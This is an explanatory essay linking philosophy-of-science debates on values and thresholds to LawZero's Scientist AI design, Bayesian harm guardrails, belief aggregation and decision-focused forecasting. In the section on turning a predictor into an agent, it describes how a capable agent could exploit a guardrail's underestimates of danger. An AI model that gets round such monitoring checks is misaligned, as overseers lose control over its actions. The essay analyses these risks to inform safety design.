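The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison requires stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty.

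Suppose that wrongly accepting a hypothesis costs C and wrongly rejecting it costs D. Accepting it is better if its probability p is high enough that

p > C / (C + D)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be with the buckles, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly approving the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold is 99.9%. A credence of 97% is enough to ship the buckles but not the drug.

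Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory assigns probability and value to the same propositions, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis is 97% probable and let the buckle maker and the drug company apply their own thresholds. He added that a scientist could not sensibly choose one threshold for everyone, because people use the same hypothesis for many purposes and an error is more serious for some purposes than for others.

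Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 97% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 97%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. On Jeffrey's view, someone can be 97% sure of something without also having to accept a hypothesis about how sure she is. This seems logically right, but a working scientist usually has to calculate the 97% and decide when to stop checking the calculation.

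Later critics focused on the work that comes before the final number. In 2000, Heather Douglas discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which experts examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. If an expert counts borderline slides as cancerous, her mistakes will tend to cause too much regulation, and if she counts them as harmless, too little. She could avoid this choice by giving each slide a probability. With 10 clear tumours and 10 borderline slides at 40% each, she would report an expected 14. But she would still have to decide which slides to re-examine, and a large study involves thousands of such decisions.

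Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg made a similar argument about climate models in 2010. Scientists built these models over decades, and the models' probabilities partly reflect which quantities they tried hardest to get right. Katie Steele added in 2012 that scientific advisers often have to translate their credences into a standard vocabulary. The United Nations climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, so an adviser whose credence hovers around 66% has to choose whether to use the word.

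Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's ideal in 2013 by suggesting that scientists hedge until no reasonable person would dispute what they report. Instead of 97%, a scientist might say "between 90% and 99%". The drug company would still know not to approve the drug, and the buckle maker would still know to ship the buckles. But the range doesn't help someone whose threshold is 95%. How much work to put into narrowing it depends on how much that person's decision matters.

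### The design of Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a machine much like Jeffrey's scientist. Its lead designer, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing it.

The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about what causes what and weights them by Bayes' rule. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior, and theories that predicted the data well gain weight. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaging over the theories. This average is infeasible to calculate exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this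 to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI is dangerous as an agent only if it has intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by giving probabilities. It would also carry no memory from one question to the next.

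Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain what it means for a predictor to have no goals. A classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic penalty has no preference between outcomes, but one trained to count errors on one class double does. Suppose the right answer is "yes" 30% of the time. With "yes" counted double, the average penalty for reporting q is

−2 × 0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

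which is smallest when q is 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46. As in the rescaling result, someone who saw only the 46% could not tell how much of it came from belief and how much from the extra weight on "yes".

Text written by people is another source of unwanted goals, because people write to persuade as well as to inform. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. "Newton has an apple" might become "Newton said in 1666 that he had an apple", which is true whether or not he had one. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the rewritten data should learn more about the people making them, and would treat the Earth's shape as something to infer.

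Training must also satisfy "consequence invariance", meaning that nothing the predictor learns from may depend on whether its earlier answers had good or bad results. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. Fornasiere and colleagues apply this standard only to the estimator, the part that estimates probabilities. A second part, the generator, may produce creative, misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator checks them before anyone relies on them.

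### Estimating the probability of harm

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for another AI that does have goals. The other AI proposes an action, and the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, allowing for different interpretations of the safety rules. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose it is considering three theories about a proposed action:

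| Theory | Credence | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 6.2%. With a threshold of 10%, the guardrail would allow the action, even though taking it would be a very bad idea if C were true.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule. It keeps each theory whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all likelier ones. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept. If α is 0.2, the rule drops C, because C's credence of 10% is less than 0.2 × 100%, and the resulting estimate of harm is 2%. If α is 0.05, the rule keeps C and the estimate is 50%.

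They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the rule has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never underestimating the risk. To be 95% sure of this when the true theory had a prior of 1%, designers would need an α below 0.0005. The guardrail would then have to take into account theories with very little credence, and a long list of such theories will often include one that predicts harm. The proof also requires realisability, which means that the true theory must be on the list, because a missing theory has a prior of zero.

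The same paper tests these rules in a simulation. An agent plays a slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 turns, without knowing which of 1,024 possible settings determines the rewards. The machine explodes if a single reward is too large, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. A guardrail that averaged over the theories prevented all explosions when its threshold was strict, but allowed many when it was looser. The cautious rule with a small α blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward.

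Even a guardrail given the true settings allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%. Small risks add up over repeated actions, as they do for a quantiliser. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%. Keeping the risk over the whole game below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per action.

Even with better predictions, someone would still have to decide where to put the threshold. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe it as "predefined", say it should reflect "our risk tolerances", and call for legislation and international treaties alongside the technical work. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is why LawZero has a prominent board to help with difficult decisions. A company that earns money from an AI's actions would probably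 choose a different threshold from the people who live near its data centre.

Most of Scientist AI is still a design. For the near term, the 2025 proposal suggests training existing language models to act as guardrails. It notes that researchers had tried its methods for sampling theories only on narrow subjects, with theories much shorter than a general system would need. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with much left to do. That summer, LawZero published a longer safety case by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives "semi-formal" arguments that such a predictor would be accurate and safe. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. The slot-machine simulation tests the guardrail's mathematics in a world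 where the list of theories is complete and the computer can calculate every probability, so it provides little evidence about a system that has to learn about the world from text.

### Values in the questions and thresholds

Rudner's argument clearly applies to the guardrail's threshold, but values also enter through the choice of questions. A government might ask only whether a dam will increase the supply of electricity and get an honest answer of 95%. If nobody asks whether the dam will flood villages, that risk won't influence the decision. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that human science is "rightly situated", shaped by the interests of the people who do it. They want a machine to be more detached because they are unsure whether AI can be trusted with that responsibility.

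"Will this cause harm?" is also harder to treat as a question of fact than "Will this spacecraft reach orbit?" People disagree about whether offence, lost privacy or the death of an animal counts as harm. The predictor could estimate what people would say, but somebody has to choose whose answers to estimate and how to combine them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that choosing a method for combining moral judgements is itself a moral decision.

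Their example is a moderation system that must keep or remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. If the system treats preserving history as decisive, keeping the photograph is the only permissible option. It might instead add up all the relevant considerations, giving removal 3 points and keeping 4, and permit any option with a positive score. Both options are then permissible, even though the facts about the photograph are the same.

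A threshold for harm also ignores benefits. Suppose an operation has a 2% chance of killing a patient who has a 50% chance of dying without it. A guardrail that blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of causing death would block the operation. The guardrail could instead compare operating with doing nothing, but for most decisions that means weighing different kinds of harms and benefits, which requires something much like a utility function.

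These objections show that people would still have to settle questions of value if they used Scientist AI. They are weaker as arguments against separating prediction from choice. If the threshold and the definition of harm are written down outside the predictor, people can inspect and change them without retraining it. That is much harder when a single network has learned prediction and choice together.

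### From a predictor to an agent

Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn their predictor into an agent. A short program sends the predictor a question about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question, and repeats. The whole system then has a goal even though the predictor never does. Bengio and colleagues recommend using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions, and say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and restrictions on access.

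People will also want to build such agents for ordinary purposes. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that "what the world is demanding" is agents with goals, and that he could have explained better how a predictor would help. In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit, and the predictor approves or blocks what that code does. People can read the goal of an agent built this way, but a badly chosen goal can still cause the same problems as in any other agent, except where the predictor blocks the agent's actions.

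A capable agent might also find the guardrail's mistakes, even without intending to deceive anyone. Any search for plans that score well and pass the check will favour plans whose danger the guardrail has underestimated. Bengio and colleagues list this problem as unsolved in their 2024 paper, and in their 2025 proposal they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

A forecast can influence events even if nobody builds an agent around it. Suppose depositors will rush to withdraw their money if a published forecast puts their bank's chance of failing at 50% or higher. The bank would then have a 90% chance of failing, compared with 5% if the forecast were lower. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate. Training a predictor only for accuracy wouldn't favour either one, but publishing the 90% forecast could ruin the bank.

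Fornasiere and colleagues would train the estimator only on questions of the form "What would the probability be if you answered q?" It could then give a probability of 5% if the answer were 5%, and 90% if the answer were 90%, without choosing between them. If the system must publish one, they suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast. If that means the one nearer to 50%, the system would publish 90%, and the bank would probably fail. Ignoring the consequences can therefore be dangerous when forecasts affect what they predict. A second copy of Scientist AI could check whether publishing the forecast would do harm, as the 2025 proposal suggests, but the check would need a definition of harm and a threshold.

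Critics also worry that a predictor could acquire goals by accident. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by chance. The 2025 proposal adds that ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely under the prior. But accurate predictors are also a tiny share of all possible predictors, and training finds them because it favours accuracy. So the rarity argument holds only if nothing in training favours goals. Consequence invariance is supposed to ensure this, but that still has to be tested on trained systems.

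### Serving people who disagree about the facts

So far, the predictor has given its probabilities to a single decision-maker. A system that serves several people could try to keep beliefs and values apart by combining everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and everyone's values into one utility function, then maximising expected utility. But it can then reject something that everyone wants.

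Suppose two people are considering a duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. Winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −2, and not fighting is worth 0. Each man therefore expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55

from the duel and wants to fight. If the system averages their beliefs, each has a 50% chance of winning. If it averages their utilities, the duel is worth (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 whoever wins. It therefore forbids a duel that both men prefer.

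The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no cleverer method of averaging will avoid such conflicts in general. They considered groups that maximise expected utility and meet these conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
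- The group never chooses an option if every member expects more from another one.

They proved that the only way to meet these conditions when combining beliefs is to adopt one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's. This does not solve the problem of the duel if the group still gives both men's utilities equal weight. Under the first man's beliefs, the duel is worth 0.55 to him and −1.55 to his opponent, so the group would allow it only if his utility received more than about 74% of the weight.

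The difficulty comes from the disagreement about facts. *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) uses a theorem, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, that applies when everyone uses the same probabilities. If the group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group adopts any preference that all the members share, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, but the group must use the same ones for all its choices.

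Hänni and Popper apply this to competing moral theories, and it counts against bargaining between the theories afresh for every decision. Suppose one option has value 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, and another has value 0 under the first and 1 under the second. A standard bargaining rule, due to John Nash, selects a coin toss between them, which maximises a weighted sum only if the two theories have equal weight. If the first option has value 2 instead of 1 under the first theory, the rule still selects a coin toss, but this now maximises a weighted sum only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first.

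One reply to Hylland and Zeckhauser is that the group should not always follow a unanimous preference. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler used the example of a duel to argue that agreement means little when it depends on contradictory beliefs. The two men agree to fight only because each thinks the other will probably lose, and at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances. If the group must respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the relevant probabilities, it can average beliefs and utilities separately after all. This reply is convincing for duels but less so for an investment that two partners understand well and want for different reasons. An adviser who vetoed that investment would seem to be overstepping.

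It may also help if people share what they know. The duellists, for example, might discover that each has been relying on flattering friends. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have the same credence in an event if their credences in it are common knowledge between them. But people with different priors can still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers a machine that serves people with different beliefs and utilities, and that must never adopt a plan when each of them expects another to be better. The paper shows that the machine must change the weight it gives each person's utility over time, in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predicted what it observes.

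Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and Bob thinks there is a 20% chance. The machine has 100 units of some good to distribute tomorrow, each unit is worth the same to either of them, and they start with equal weights. If it always divides the units equally, each gets 50. If it gives everything to Alice when it rains and everything to Bob when it is dry, each of them expects 80 and prefers this plan. In terms of weights, rain changes Alice's share from 50% to

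(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

and the machine then serves whoever has the greater weight. The formula is Bayes' rule, but it is applied to how much each person's values count. Hänni and Popper use a later version of this framework to justify updating the weights on moral theories.

The plan is in effect a bet between Alice and Bob, though neither may have realised they were making one. If it rains, Bob gets nothing, although his needs haven't changed. People with less education or worse information would tend to lose such bets, and so lose influence over the machine. Designers could instead keep the weights fixed and use the best available forecasts for everyone, but people would then sometimes unanimously prefer another plan. Designers who separate beliefs from values in a system for many people therefore have to decide whose mistaken beliefs should affect what the system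 does.

### Approximating where it matters

Limited computation also makes it harder to keep prediction separate from choice. Bengio and colleagues point out that quantum physics describes molecules accurately but requires too much calculation for large ones, so a machine with limited resources will rely on the rougher theories of chemistry and, for still larger systems, on biology. They conclude that the choice of theory should depend on the context. A rough theory is accurate about some things at the expense of others, and which errors are tolerable depends on what people will use the theory for.

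Suppose a reactor is probably at about 300 degrees, but there is a 10% chance that a fault has raised it to about 400. If the temperature varies around each figure with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the probability that it is above 380 is about 9.8%. Running the reactor above 380 degrees would cause damage costing 50 units, and shutting it down costs 1. Running it therefore has an expected cost of 4.9, so the operator should shut it down.

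Now suppose the computer can store only a single bell curve. A curve with the correct mean of 310 and the correct standard deviation of about 32 puts the probability of a temperature above 380 at only 1.3%. Running the reactor then appears to cost about 0.7, so the operator leaves it on. A curve with a standard deviation of 55 describes the temperature less well overall, but it puts the probability of danger at about 10% and leads to the right decision. If damage cost only 5 units, leaving the reactor on would be correct, and the first curve would also lead to the right decision.

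In *Approximate Inference for the Loss-Calibrated Bayesian* (2011), Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani developed a general method for such cases and illustrated it with the example of a nuclear power plant. Standard methods approximate the agent's beliefs with the closest simple distribution. Their method alternates between choosing an act and fitting a distribution to the beliefs *multiplied by* the utility of that act. The approximation is therefore most accurate where the result matters most, but it no longer represents the agent's beliefs alone, so someone with different stakes should not rely on it.

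Research on "predict, then optimise" finds a similar conflict in ordinary forecasting. Suppose a courier can take a main road, which always takes 40 minutes, or a short cut. The short cut takes 20 minutes at traffic levels 0, 1 and 2, and 80 minutes at level 3. A forecaster has to describe these times with a straight line:

| Traffic level | Actual time on the short cut | Best-fitting line | Alternative line |
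|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 44 | 29 |
| 3 | 80 | 62 | 41 |

The best-fitting line has a total squared error of 1,080, compared with 1,836 for the alternative. But if the courier uses the best-fitting line, they take the main road at level 2 and waste 20 minutes. With the alternative line, they choose the right route at every level. Another courier, whose main road took 70 minutes, would choose wrongly with the alternative line at level 3, because she would take the 80-minute short cut.

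Priya Donti, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, used real data on electricity demand to train forecasters for scheduling power generation. A shortage cost 100 times as much as a surplus of the same size. A neural network trained for ordinary accuracy made the smallest forecasting errors, but a network trained directly on the cost of the resulting schedules did 38.6% better on that cost. It did only 8.6% better on cost than a network trained on forecasting errors weighted by their cost, so most of the benefit came from weighting the errors.

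The conflict depends on the model being too simple. If the forecaster could draw a curve through all four of the short cut's times, the same forecast would serve both couriers. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas tested their decision-based training on finding short routes and choosing investments, and it helped most when the prediction model could not represent the true relationship. Later work by Elmachtoub and others showed that when the model can represent that relationship and there is enough data, forecasting first and then deciding works better than decision-based training. This supports the hope behind Scientist AI that more computing power will make its answers more useful to everyone, but no computer will be powerful enough to model the whole world exactly.

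Values can also guide which conditions a predictor simulates without biasing its estimates. Suppose all reactor accidents happen in 1% of operating conditions, and in those conditions the probability of an accident is 1%. The overall probability is then 0.01%. If engineers run 10,000 simulations of conditions chosen at random, they can expect one accident, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If they instead run 5,000 of the simulations in the dangerous conditions, they can expect about 50. They can then multiply the accident rate in those simulations by 1%, the frequency of the dangerous conditions, to get a much more reliable estimate of the overall probability.

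Bengio and colleagues suggest a related safeguard for errors that remain because computation is limited. The predictor would give a range around each estimate, and the guardrail would be stricter when the range was wide. For example, if the predictor put the probability of harm at 0.8%, with a range from 0.3% to 2%, a guardrail with a threshold of 1% could use the upper figure and block the action. Someone still has to decide how to divide the simulations among subjects. If half go to reactor accidents, the predictor will be less accurate about crop diseases. A farmer who asks about her wheat should then get a wider range, but the estimate itself should not shift towards the engineers' concerns.
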